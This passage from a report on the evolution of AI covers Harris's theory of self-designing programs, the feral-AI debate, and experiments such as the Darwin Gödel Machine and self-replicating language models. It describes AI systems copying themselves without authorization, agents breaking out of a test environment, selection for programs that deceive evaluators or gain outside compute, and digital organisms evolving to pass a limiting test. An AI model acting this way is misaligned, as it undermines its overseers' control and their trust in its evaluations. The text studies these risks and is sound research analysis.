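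As evidence that the threat is close, Müller and colleagues cite two studies, from 2025 and 2026, in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or without authorization. They note that evolution didn't cause the copying, but say that such copying makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible. Two readers of Boudry's essay mentioned a more recent incident, in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that agents can act outside the limits people set, but evolution would also require copies that inherit changes and compete over many generations.

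*Evolvable AI* asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the ancestors of the coronavirus had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have bred AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood the comparison. They meant that people already knew before the pandemic how such diseases arise, and could have restricted those routes through tighter regulation. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects that foreseeing which feral AI would cause trouble will be just as hard.

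Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society, Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that the principle leaves out the harm done by giving up a technology. He blames it for resistance to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of coal and other deadly fuels, and for the suspension of a COVID vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused more often. He allows that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a special rule.

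This disagreement matters less because both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. They also agree that breeding and uncontrolled evolution have different results, and that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. Boudry even finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. The downsides he worries about grow if governments take complete central control over the reproduction of AI, as the HUN-REN press release recommends.

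The sides disagree more about what would follow an escape. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI hunting feral AI. He notes that parasites almost never wipe out the species they live on. But unlike a parasite, which needs living hosts, escaped software would need people only while they supplied its computers and electricity.

### People and machines that reproduce together

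In breeding, people and machines remain separate lineages, and people control how the machines reproduce. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey considers what would happen if they reproduced together. He imagines a law under which everyone has a personal AI device and parents copy the contents of theirs onto their children's. If an assistant's advice helps a couple raise three children, its contents are copied onto three devices, but if its advice ruins their lives and they have no children, its contents are not passed on. Selection then acts on each person and device together, and Rainey expects the two to become more dependent on each other.

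He illustrates selection on pairs with an experiment on bacteria. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which differed only in a fluorescent protein, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and started two new wells from each, using samples of about 100 cells. When they chose the wells at random, the green bacteria, which grew faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells with the most even mixture, both colours persisted. The experimenters were in effect breeding communities, and their selection between wells outweighed the green bacteria's faster growth within each well.

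The idea depends on strict inheritance within families. If an assistant could also spread to strangers, it might become common even if it harmed the family that owned it. Updates from the manufacturer would weaken inheritance too. If each yearly update kept 90 per cent of what made a family's assistant different from others, only about 4 per cent (0.9³⁰) would remain after a human generation of 30 years. Rainey also worries that a state or a religious group could interfere with what parents pass on and spread algorithms that serve its own interests, which would let some people influence the evolution of others through their machines.

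Even if a person and an AI became one unit of evolution, they wouldn't necessarily become one mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organization they would need to become one.

Rainey's 2026 article adds two other possibilities. AI that never reproduces could still affect which people have children by shaping how they live and make decisions. Or AI could evolve in its own lineages and form partnerships with people, as separate species do in a symbiosis.

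Rainey thinks businesses may already provide suitable conditions for a combined lineage. Yudkowsky had argued that companies barely evolve because a spin-off can't copy its parent's senior people. If an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, the company's owners could copy it to a new site and recruit staff there. The new company would resemble its parent, and competition could favour the companies that reproduced most reliably. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

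People might not remain in charge of such a combination. Rainey compares it to the merger of two microbes that produced the first eukaryotic cells. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. He warns that people could end up like the mitochondrion, and that having built the AI would not protect them.

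## The view that selection will act on machines that design their successors

Boudry and Friederich point out that selection can still act on machines that plan their own changes, even if the process isn't blind. Suppose two mining robots each design the next model in their line. One digs fast but designs poor successors, and the other digs slowly but designs good ones. After a few generations the slow digger's line may be larger, even though an earlier machine planned every robot in it. On this view, design supplies the variants, and selection determines which designers' lines continue.

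Hendrycks expected designed variants to compete, as did Müller and colleagues, but they didn't work out the consequences mathematically. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) does so for programs that design their descendants while people decide how much computing power those descendants get. It starts from a standard model of biological evolution and replaces that model's account of mutation.

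### The biological model

A population contains a limited number of types. Type n has fitness fₙ, and Qₙₘ is the probability that an offspring of a type m parent belongs to type n. If yₙ(t) is the number of individuals of type n in generation t, the next generation is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Each type m leaves fₘyₘ offspring, and Q distributes them among the types.

Without mutation, average fitness can't fall. If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the transmission term is then zero. The selection term is the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, which is never negative. This is a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection.

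With mutation, average fitness can fall. Suppose type A has a fitness of 2, type B has a fitness of 1, and a tenth of each type's offspring belong to the other type. If everyone is an A at first, only 90 per cent of the next generation are As, and average fitness drops from 2 to 1.9. It keeps dropping until selection adds As as fast as mutation removes them, which happens when about 82 per cent are As and the average is 1.82. A population that starts with only Bs rises to the same mixture.

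The type with the highest fitness doesn't always win, either. DNA mutations are small and roughly reversible, so Harris models them as random steps on a landscape whose height is fitness. Around a single peak, the population's long-run growth per generation is

λ = h × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where h is the height of the peak, d is the number of traits, and ν is the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the peak's width. With two traits, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation gives a growth of 0.76. A peak of height 1.2 that is ten times as wide gives 1.09. The lower peak wins because mutation spoils fewer of its offspring, as in Bull and colleagues' model. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and Harris cites experiments with viruses that confirmed it.

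### A tree of programs

A program that redesigns itself may produce a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. The number of different programs that fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a line of redesigned programs is very unlikely to return to an earlier one. Because every generation contains new programs, the population cannot settle into a fixed mixture.

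Harris therefore arranges the programs as an infinite tree. The starting program is the root, each branch leads to a possible successor, and nothing leads back. The equation stays the same, but its symbols have new meanings:

- Qₙₘ is the probability that program m, if it produces a successor at all, produces program n. The program's own code determines this. People can decline to run what a program proposes, but they have no control over what it proposes.
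- fₘ is the amount of computing resources that people give to program m's descendants. They might base it on how well the program does some assigned task, or on their own judgement after talking to it or testing its successors. A program that can never produce a successor has a fitness of zero.

While people set the fitness, this is a kind of breeding, but an unusual one, because the animals design their own young.

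### The lineage exponent

Suppose the fast digger has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while the slow digger has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. If both start with one robot, the fast digger's line has 3 robots in every later generation. The slow digger's line has an average of 1 robot in the first generation, 1.5 in the second, 2.25 in the third and 3.375 in the fourth, when it overtakes the fast digger's line and stays ahead.

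Harris measures this kind of success with what he calls the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of program n, and let Zₙ(s) be the total amount of its descendants after s generations. The lineage exponent is

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

In each generation the total is multiplied by the average fitness of the lineage's current members, so the exponent is the long-run geometric mean of those averages. It is 1 for the fast digger and 1.5 for the slow one, because the fast digger's early factor of 3 counts for less and less as the generations pass.

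A lineage with an exponent of 1.5 outgrows one with 1.4 by a factor of about 1,000 every 100 generations. The second lineage may still be growing, but its share of the population goes to zero. Equal exponents don't guarantee that both lineages survive. If one always has a fitness of 1 and the other has fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on in successive generations, both exponents are 1, but the second lineage's total shrinks as 1/t, where t is the number of generations.

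A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes all the descendant's offspring and so must grow at least as fast in the long run. The root therefore has the highest exponent in the tree. A program with a lower exponent can leave many descendants for a while, but its lineage's share of the population eventually shrinks toward zero, a process Harris calls winnowing.

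Some lineages have no exponent because the running geometric mean of their fitness never settles. This happens, for example, when fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in blocks that get longer fast enough. Harris gives such lineages a lower and an upper exponent, the two values between which the mean keeps swinging. One lineage is certain to take over from another if its lower exponent exceeds the other's upper exponent.

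### A tree with two branches at every step

In Harris's main example, every program designs one of two successors with equal probability, one fitter than itself and the other less fit by the same amount. The root has a fitness of 1. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on, so after t steps

f = 1 ± 1/2 ± 1/4 ± … ± 1/2ᵗ

with a plus for each step up and a minus for each step down. Fitness always stays between 0 and 2. The lineage exponent of a program is f + 1/2ᵗ, the value its descendants would approach if every later step went up.

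| Steps taken | Fitness | Lineage exponent | Share of the third generation descended from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the root) | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Up | 1.5 | 2 | 90% |
| Down | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| Up, up | 1.75 | 2 | 52.5% |
| Up, down | 1.25 | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| Down, up | 0.75 | 1 | 7.5% |
| Down, down | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5% |

The root's exponent can't exceed 2, because no program's fitness does. It reaches 2 because of the paths that begin with many steps up. Only one path in 1,024 begins with ten, but from then on every program on those paths has a fitness of at least 1.998, whatever steps follow. Their initial rarity reduces the total only by a constant factor, whose effect disappears when we take the s-th root for large s, so the exponent is at least 1.998. Requiring more initial steps up brings this lower bound as close to 2 as we like.

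So if a lineage takes even one step down, its share of the population shrinks toward zero. This includes the lineage of the program that went up and then down, even though that program is fitter than the root. Average fitness in the first four generations, counting the root's as the first, is 1, 1, 1.25 and 1.45, and it approaches 2 in later generations.

The programs in this example design poorly. Half of their successors are worse than they are, and the gains and losses cancel, so the transmission term in the Price equation is zero and selection produces all of the improvement. If the programs could distinguish good designs from bad ones, the transmission term would also be positive and fitness would rise faster.

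### When fitness rises

The result depends on that particular tree. More generally, Harris shows how fitness behaves under four sets of assumptions. Here M is the highest fitness that any line of design starting from the root can reach or approach arbitrarily closely, and η is a minimum probability that is the same for every program.

| Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| None beyond the tree | Fitness can rise, fall or swing, and can even go to zero |
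| Every program has at least a chance η of a successor as fit as itself, and M is finite | The long-run geometric mean of average fitness is at least ηM |
| Every program has at least a chance η of producing a locked copy of itself, and M is finite | Average fitness approaches M, and so does the fitness of nearly every program |
| The same chance of a locked copy, but fitness has no upper limit | Average fitness keeps reaching new heights, but much of the population can have a fitness of zero |

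A tree with no branches, in which each program can design only one successor, is enough to produce the first result. Even if fitness halves with each generation, people have no better program to run on their computers. If each model in a laboratory designs only the next one, selection could act only between laboratories. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI to design a less capable successor, but a temporary decline may be necessary for later success.

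For the second result, we count only the descendants that are at least as fit as their parents. A program with fitness f passes at least a fraction η of its growth to such successors, and they do the same, so this part of its lineage grows by at least ηf per generation. If η is 0.1 and M is 2, this lower bound is only 0.2.

Average fitness may also never settle. In one of Harris's examples, a main line of programs has a fitness of 1. If η is 0.5, half of their successors continue the main line and the other half start side lines, whose fitness is 0 or 0.5 in alternate generations. Half of the offspring in a side line are as fit as their parents, and the rest can't reproduce. This works out to an average fitness that eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.625 forever, even though the main line never gets worse.

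The third result uses a stronger condition, which Harris calls η-locking. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. Suppose M is 2 and η is 0.1, and consider all the locked copies with a fitness above 1.9. Some program must have a fitness above 1.9, say 1.95, since M is 2, and its locked copies multiply by 1.95 per generation. Everything outside this group grows more slowly:

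- Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9.
- Unlocked programs with a higher fitness multiply by up to 2, but at least a tenth of their successors are locked copies that join the group. That leaves a growth of at most 1.8 outside it.

The group therefore takes over the population. This holds for any threshold between (1 − η)M and M, so nearly the whole population ends up as close to M as we like.

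Without an upper limit on fitness, a new program can be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its successors vastly outnumber every earlier locked copy. If 10 per cent of those successors are locked copies, 1 per cent are an even fitter program and the rest are useless, about 89 per cent of the population has a fitness of zero. The same thing can happen again in the next generation. Harris doesn't know whether average fitness could also keep returning to low values under these assumptions.

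People could impose an upper limit on fitness, since they set it, for example with a rule that no program's descendants may get more than ten times its own computing power in one generation. But people care about usefulness, which the theorem doesn't cover. Harris shows that if the average usefulness of programs with a given fitness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, expected usefulness approaches its value at M, which needn't be its highest value. If programs reach a fitness above 1.5 only by exploiting weaknesses in the tests, selection will carry the population past the point where it is most useful.

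Requiring usefulness to be bounded excludes catastrophes of unlimited size. Even if 99.999 per cent of ten million programs are close to the highest fitness, 100 are not, and one of those might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Selection for deception

Harris then splits fitness into two parts. A program has some real capability c and some strategy d for deceiving its evaluators, and its fitness is

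f = f_C(c) + f_D(d)

Harris assumes that successors inherit capability and deceptiveness independently, so deceptive programs are neither better nor worse than honest ones at designing capable successors. Deception here doesn't require intention, and he considers it unhelpful to talk about a program's intentions in this context. The variable d could stand for any feature that gets a program more resources than its capability justifies.

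If fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a chance η of making a locked copy, the contributions of capability and deception to fitness both approach their highest reachable values. Suppose capability can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.5. Total fitness then approaches 2, which requires the maximum of both. Selection therefore favours capable programs, but it doesn't favour honest ones among them.

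An honest program with the maximum capability multiplies by 1.5 per generation, and an equally capable deceptive one by 2. If there is initially one deceptive program for every million honest ones, the deceptive line catches up after 48 generations. A smaller reward for deception delays this but doesn't prevent it. If deception adds 0.01 to the multiplier instead of 0.5, the deceptive line catches up after about 2,080 generations.

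The outcome can change if the two features aren't independent. Suppose every 0.1 of fitness that a program gains by deception lowers its capability by 0.2, perhaps because it has less computing power left for the task. Then the fittest program is completely honest. If the loss is only 0.05, the fittest program deceives as much as it can. Alternatively, a more capable program may be better at deceiving people, and selection for capability alone would then increase deception.

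Evaluators can also punish deception. If a deceptive program gains 0.5 when it succeeds and loses 2 when evaluators catch it, it loses on average once they catch more than one attempt in five. But programs probably differ in how easily evaluators catch them, and those caught less than a fifth of the time would still spread.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria instead of human judgement. People would allocate computing power according to, for example, a program's performance on a well-defined computational task. A program would then gain nothing by influencing its evaluators' opinions. He presents this as a provisional conclusion and says that it wouldn't prevent reward hacking, in which a program gets a high score without doing what the test's designers wanted. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, selection by a purely numerical criterion made the agents worse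 at arithmetic.

Removing human judgement would also end selection against some faults that only people can currently catch. Nobody has an automatic test for whether advice to a patient was honest or whether a plan would harm bystanders, but people who read a program's answers will sometimes notice. A compromise would be to let people veto programs but not award programs extra resources. Deception would still help a program escape a veto, but a deceptive program couldn't get more resources than an equally capable honest program that nobody vetoes.

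### Locked copies in practice

The favourable results all depend on the locked copies. Software is easy to copy exactly, and people could do the locking themselves. A laboratory could keep each program's files and devote a tenth of the computing power that the program is awarded to exact copies, whatever the program proposes. The condition is less plausible if the programs have to meet it unaided, because every program that could ever arise must have at least the same minimum chance of making a locked copy. It fails, for example, in a line where each program is half as likely as its parent to make one.

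The model also assumes that a locked copy's fitness never changes. It allows for better programs to overtake the copy, but not for people to change what they reward. People will have to change their tests when the old ones become too easy, and a program that did well on the old tests may do badly on the new ones. A mining robot with a locked design would have the same problem once the easy ore ran out.

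Occasional failures of the lock may matter less. If one locked copy in a thousand started redesigning itself again, the best line would lose only about 0.1 per cent of its growth per generation. By Eigen's formula, a design with an advantage slightly larger than that could persist. But this is only an analogy, and Harris lists weaker forms of locking among the open questions.

When fitness has an upper limit, locked copies take over the population and almost none of the programs design anything new any more, which is awkward for a theory of self-designing machines. In one of Harris's examples, a single line of designers improves from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on, without ever reaching 1. Its share of the population shrinks towards zero, yet the locked copies that do best in each period all come from it. A laboratory that followed this scheme would have to avoid losing those few designers by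 accident.

Harris's equation can't represent such an accident because it tracks expected amounts, which can include fractions of a program. When there are few programs, chance can change the outcome. For example, a program that designs only three successors, each with a 10 per cent chance of being a locked copy, has a 73 per cent chance of making no locked copies.

The convergence may also be slow. In the example above, locked copies multiply by 1.95 each generation and the other programs by 1.9. If the locked copies begin as one in a million, they need about 530 generations to match the others in number. That is about 130 years if a generation takes three months, or a year and a half if it takes a day.

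### What the model leaves out

People still help design successors, even by the laboratories' own figures, although the model gives them no part in it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development and works fully autonomously in no area, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task under human supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also self-reported, estimates that its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March, and describes humans as "still central". The nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly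 twice as fast with help from AI*.

People who help to design a successor influence Q as well as f. They can try to train the successor not to deceive, as developers could with flattery, instead of only refusing to reward deception. The model fits a later stage, in which programs design their successors and people only allocate resources.

Harris also assumes that every program has a single parent, which rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of older ones. But Boudry and Friederich noted that AI developers constantly borrow from each other. If the slow digger's descendants copied the fast digger's arm, the fast digger's line could die out while its arm became universal. The lineage exponent would correctly predict the end of the line but could not predict the spread of the arm.

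A program's fitness in the model doesn't depend on which other programs are running. If three programs instead competed as in rock, paper, scissors, each would do well when the one it beats was common. Their shares might then rise and fall in turn, and the population would have no fixed highest fitness to approach, even if all three were locked.

The theorems also assume that each program has fixed probabilities of producing its various successors, whatever its rivals or evaluators do. A program that could read the evaluators' tests might design a successor specifically to pass them. Fitness and skill at exploiting the tests would then both rise with less help from selection. People would probably respond by changing the tests, and the theorems don't cover a fitness function that keeps changing.

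Collusion between programs could weaken Harris's remedy, which is to remove human judges so that programs can't deceive them. An automated assessment may use AI to grade the answers, and if the graders and candidates can communicate or are closely related, they might favour one another. Harris doesn't model this or other coalitions.

Harris's most serious omission is the possibility that machines might acquire resources for themselves. He assumes that people control the computers, as they did when he wrote. His mathematics doesn't require this assumption, because it works the same way however fitness is determined. If programs rented computers with their own earnings, or took them without permission, selection would favour the programs that obtained the most computing power, as in Müller and colleagues' ecosystem scenario.

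This could begin while people still allocate most of the resources. Suppose they give the best programs enough to multiply by 1.5 in each generation, and one program in a million obtains enough extra elsewhere to multiply by 1.6. The additional 0.1 plays the same role in the equation as the gain from deception, so under the same assumptions selection favours both capability and skill at obtaining outside resources. That program's descendants would be as numerous as the other programs after about 214 generations. Objective criteria wouldn't prevent this, because the extra resources don't come from the evaluators. People would have to keep the programs from reaching outside computers or money.

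## What experiments with evolving and self-modifying programs show

Harris's theorems describe self-designing programs over unlimited generations. Experiments cover far fewer generations, but they give some idea of how much blind variation, design and selection each contribute. In the earliest experiments, nobody designed the variants.

### Organisms made of code

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a computer world called Tierra. Thomas Ray, a biologist, wrote a program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself. He put it into a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, or 750 such programs. The program located its own beginning and end, requested a free block of the same size, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The system occasionally flipped a random bit. Once the memory was full, a routine called the reaper deleted old or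 faulty programs to make room. The system did not score the programs, so those that made the most copies before the reaper deleted them became common.

In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks a program. Ray therefore invented a language with only 32 five-bit instructions, so that every five-bit pattern was a valid instruction. Jump instructions also used a short pattern instead of a numbered address. The system jumped to the nearest matching pattern in memory, much as a molecule binds to whichever nearby molecule fits.

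Parasites could evolve because a program could write only in its own block but could run instructions that belonged to others. Some mutants lost their copying instructions, but when they searched for the pattern that marked those instructions, the system found a neighbour's, which they could run instead. A typical parasite had 45 instructions, so it had to copy little more than half as much as its host. Hosts that parasites couldn't use then spread, and so did programs that exploited the parasites. Later, some programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats exploited these groups.

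Nobody had designed or rewarded a parasite. Ray thought parasites could emerge this way only because the programs copied themselves. If the simulator had copied them, he would have had to specify in advance which ones to copy. But he had also designed a language that tolerates mutation, and he doubted that programs in ordinary machine code could evolve much.

In Avida, programs also copy themselves, but they earn extra processor time for performing certain logical operations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues report that populations often evolved complex operations that needed many instructions to work together, provided that simpler operations were rewarded too. The complex operations built on simpler ones that had evolved earlier, and the first programs to perform a complex operation differed from their parents by only one or two mutations.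 Rewarding simple operations let selection proceed in small steps, which the robot with the stronger motor and bigger battery lacked. The mutations were random, but the researchers chose which operations to reward.

Charles Ofria, one of the researchers on that study, also found that digital organisms can evolve to pass a test meant to limit them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how he tried to stop organisms from copying themselves any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, ran the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and organisms had evolved that passed by not copying themselves when they received those inputs.

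Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed such a task half of the time had an even chance of passing the test and, if it passed, could copy itself faster afterwards. He eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main environment and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

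This is deception in Harris's sense, which doesn't require intention. The test gave deception an advantage, because a faster mutant could survive only if it was slow while Ofria's system measured it. Making the test more realistic helped somewhat, but only measuring mutants in the real environment removed the advantage.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are hardly ever possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested whether changes helped instead of requiring proof.

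Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that gives it tools and a way of working. The language model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the code. Each of the 80 rounds has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another language model reads the parent's record on a task it failed and proposes one improvement.
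3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of test tasks it solves and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half of the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, against about 0.05 for one that solves a fifth of them. Once the better agent has four offspring, its weight is down to 0.1. In a natural population, success usually doesn't count against a parent like this, and parents eventually die. Here every agent stays available.

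Zhang and colleagues tested agents on two sets of programming tasks: SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The best agent solved 50 per cent of SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent, and 38 per cent of Polyglot, up from 14 per cent. The improvements included a tool that edits part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best.

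The researchers also ran the system with parts of it removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, so the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |

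When the starting agent made every change, later agents could get better at the tasks, but their improvements couldn't help with design. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 when agents redesigned themselves and had an archive. When agents redesigned themselves without an archive, a bad change became the starting point for the next one. The SWE-bench score then rose by only 3 points, and the Polyglot score didn't rise at all.

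Self-modification achieved almost nothing without an archive of earlier agents to go back to. Removing self-modification reduced the 30-point gain on SWE-bench by 11 points, and removing the archive reduced it by 27. These reductions add up to more than the whole gain, so the two parts depended on each other. The archive helped more when the agents in it could also become better designers.

Always using the best agent as the parent also did worse than the full system. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. By keeping such agents, an archive can let a lineage get past a temporary drop in score where ordinary selection would stall.

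These comparisons isolate the effects of self-modification and the archive better than they isolate the effect of design over blind variation, because no version made random changes. In every version, a language model proposed each change after studying a failure. The model could see the hidden tests for the failed task, although Zhang and colleagues found no sign that agents had memorized answers. The comparisons are also uneven because a run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000.

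Selection probably also exaggerated some of the gain, because picking the best of many agents by their scores on a few tasks favours agents that scored well partly by chance. The winning Polyglot agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used to select it, but only 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both. But much of the improvement was real, since the agent that developed on SWE-bench also solved 28.9 per cent of the Polyglot tasks.

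People wrote the rule for choosing parents, and the agents couldn't change it. In this report's terms, the system breeds programs that redesign themselves, which is close to Harris's model.

According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of a whole clade, which is an agent together with all its descendants. This resembles Harris's lineage exponent, which also judges a program by its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task, so it improves without having offspring. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can edit even the procedure by which they modify themselves, and reports gains across different fields.

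### A market that nobody explained to the agents

The language model that proposed changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine had information about what the changes were for. Pilgrim and colleagues withheld this information in their experiment. Their 20 agents all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

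Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined it 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token, or piece of a word, that the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude wrote a prompt for its replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude had instructions to vary the prompt but didn't know what the market paid for, and the agents got no feedback.

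An agent in the first market breaks even if it answers 80 per cent of the problems correctly. The average agent began at 37 per cent and so lost 215 units per round, a rate that would bankrupt it in the fifth round. In the second market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, but the average agent used 309 at first.

Accuracy rose to 94 per cent in the first market, where prompts came to include instructions to check the work carefully. In the second, where one prompt began "You are a silent calculator", answers shrank to an average of 160 tokens and accuracy collapsed, because the model multiplies better when it writes out its working. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and answer length was 0.82.

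Agents inherited their prompts only loosely, because Claude could rewrite the whole prompt. To measure the effect of rewriting alone, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third condition in which the system removed two random agents per round and chose parents at random. This makes the selection term of the Price equation zero on average and leaves only the transmission term. Accuracy in this condition ended 57 percentage points higher than in the market that charged for tokens. Turnover was similar, since about two agents per round went bankrupt in that market, so if rewriting had the same effect in both, selection accounts for the whole difference. This estimate is rough, because rewriting may affect terse prompts differently.

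Selection worked quickly. Each run of that market made only 50 replacements over 25 rounds, two and a half times the population. Yet in eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened when agents were removed at random.

### Language models that copy themselves

In the simulated market, an outside program did the copying. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested whether language models could do more of the copying themselves. The simplest way is to copy the file that holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But an exact copy provides no variation, so Hintze also tried methods that make errors.

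One experiment follows von Neumann's scheme. The description, which Hintze calls a genome, is the 1,791-character text of a program. A protected environment called the box runs the program, which builds a small language model and trains it to reproduce the text. The box then prompts the model, and whatever it outputs becomes the next genome.

Over three generations, 43 of 60 recitations were exact, and every mistake in the other 17 was fatal. When Hintze added text that the program ignores, one copy had "evs." in place of "ever" and still worked. All 20 of its offspring inherited the change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

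So that selection could have an effect, he added 48 "gene" lines that adjusted the model's settings in small steps, and began with a poor copier. Each organism had a fixed amount of computation, and whatever it didn't use for its own training went to producing offspring. The first one had enough for 24 offspring, but only about 5.5 per cent of its copies were exact, or 1.3 of the 24. After 16 generations in a population of 100, 92 per cent of copies were exact.

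Two mutations produced most of this improvement. Each deleted a line break and so disabled two gene lines. One made the network slightly larger, and the other made it learn faster. All 88 working organisms in the last generation carried both. The mutations were random, but Hintze had designed the gene lines so that damage to one would change a setting only a little.

The results depended heavily on how success was defined. In an earlier run, the system chose parents by how few resources they needed for training, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out a generation later.

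Hintze also followed single lineages to see what happens to traits that are not under selection. One genome carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of them and the model could answer only 84 of the questions. Another genome carried a table of 64 letters that controlled a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. At each step, an outside program tried the best of 20 offspring first and continued with one that could reproduce. After 107 steps, the table produced perfect play. The model was deliberately trained to be uncertain about those letters, so that variation occurred where it might help. About 16 of 20 offspring were identical to their parent everywhere else.

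Evolution worked less well when the weights themselves were the genome. The model wrote a program that copied its weights with random changes, about one per copy at the highest mutation rate. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four rates. Their average skill at the block game rose from 50 per cent to only 57 to 60 per cent, because most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying program.

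At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, but 12 stopped mutating. In nearly all the working organisms of these 12, a new "#" in the program had turned the rest of the mutation line into a comment, which the computer ignores. Organisms with this change had no defective offspring, so they took over. Selection thus produced exact copying, which engineers would aim for if they wanted machines not to evolve. But this isn't a reliable safeguard, because it happened where nearly all effective changes were harmful, and a lineage that stops varying keeps whatever traits it already has.

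Finally, Hintze tried a pre-trained model, Qwen3-0.6B, which is small by current standards. Its offspring started with random weights and learned from two billion tokens of the parent's output. They copied the genome almost perfectly but regained only about a third of the parent's lead over random guessing on standard tests. Making one copy took about two days on a rented data-centre chip. Hintze estimates that making 100 copies with five times as much training would take four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card.

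For now, the models that can evolve with little compute are tiny and specialized. Five of nine leading models could write a working genome when Hintze prompted them to, but none of the 18 smaller models he ran locally could. Qwen3-0.6B could pass on a genome only because he had first trained it to output one from memory.

### Learning without reproduction

An agent's behaviour can also drift without reproduction. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) kept their language models' weights fixed and added the record of earlier actions and rewards to each new prompt. Each agent "inherited" only its own past, word for word, or its group's.

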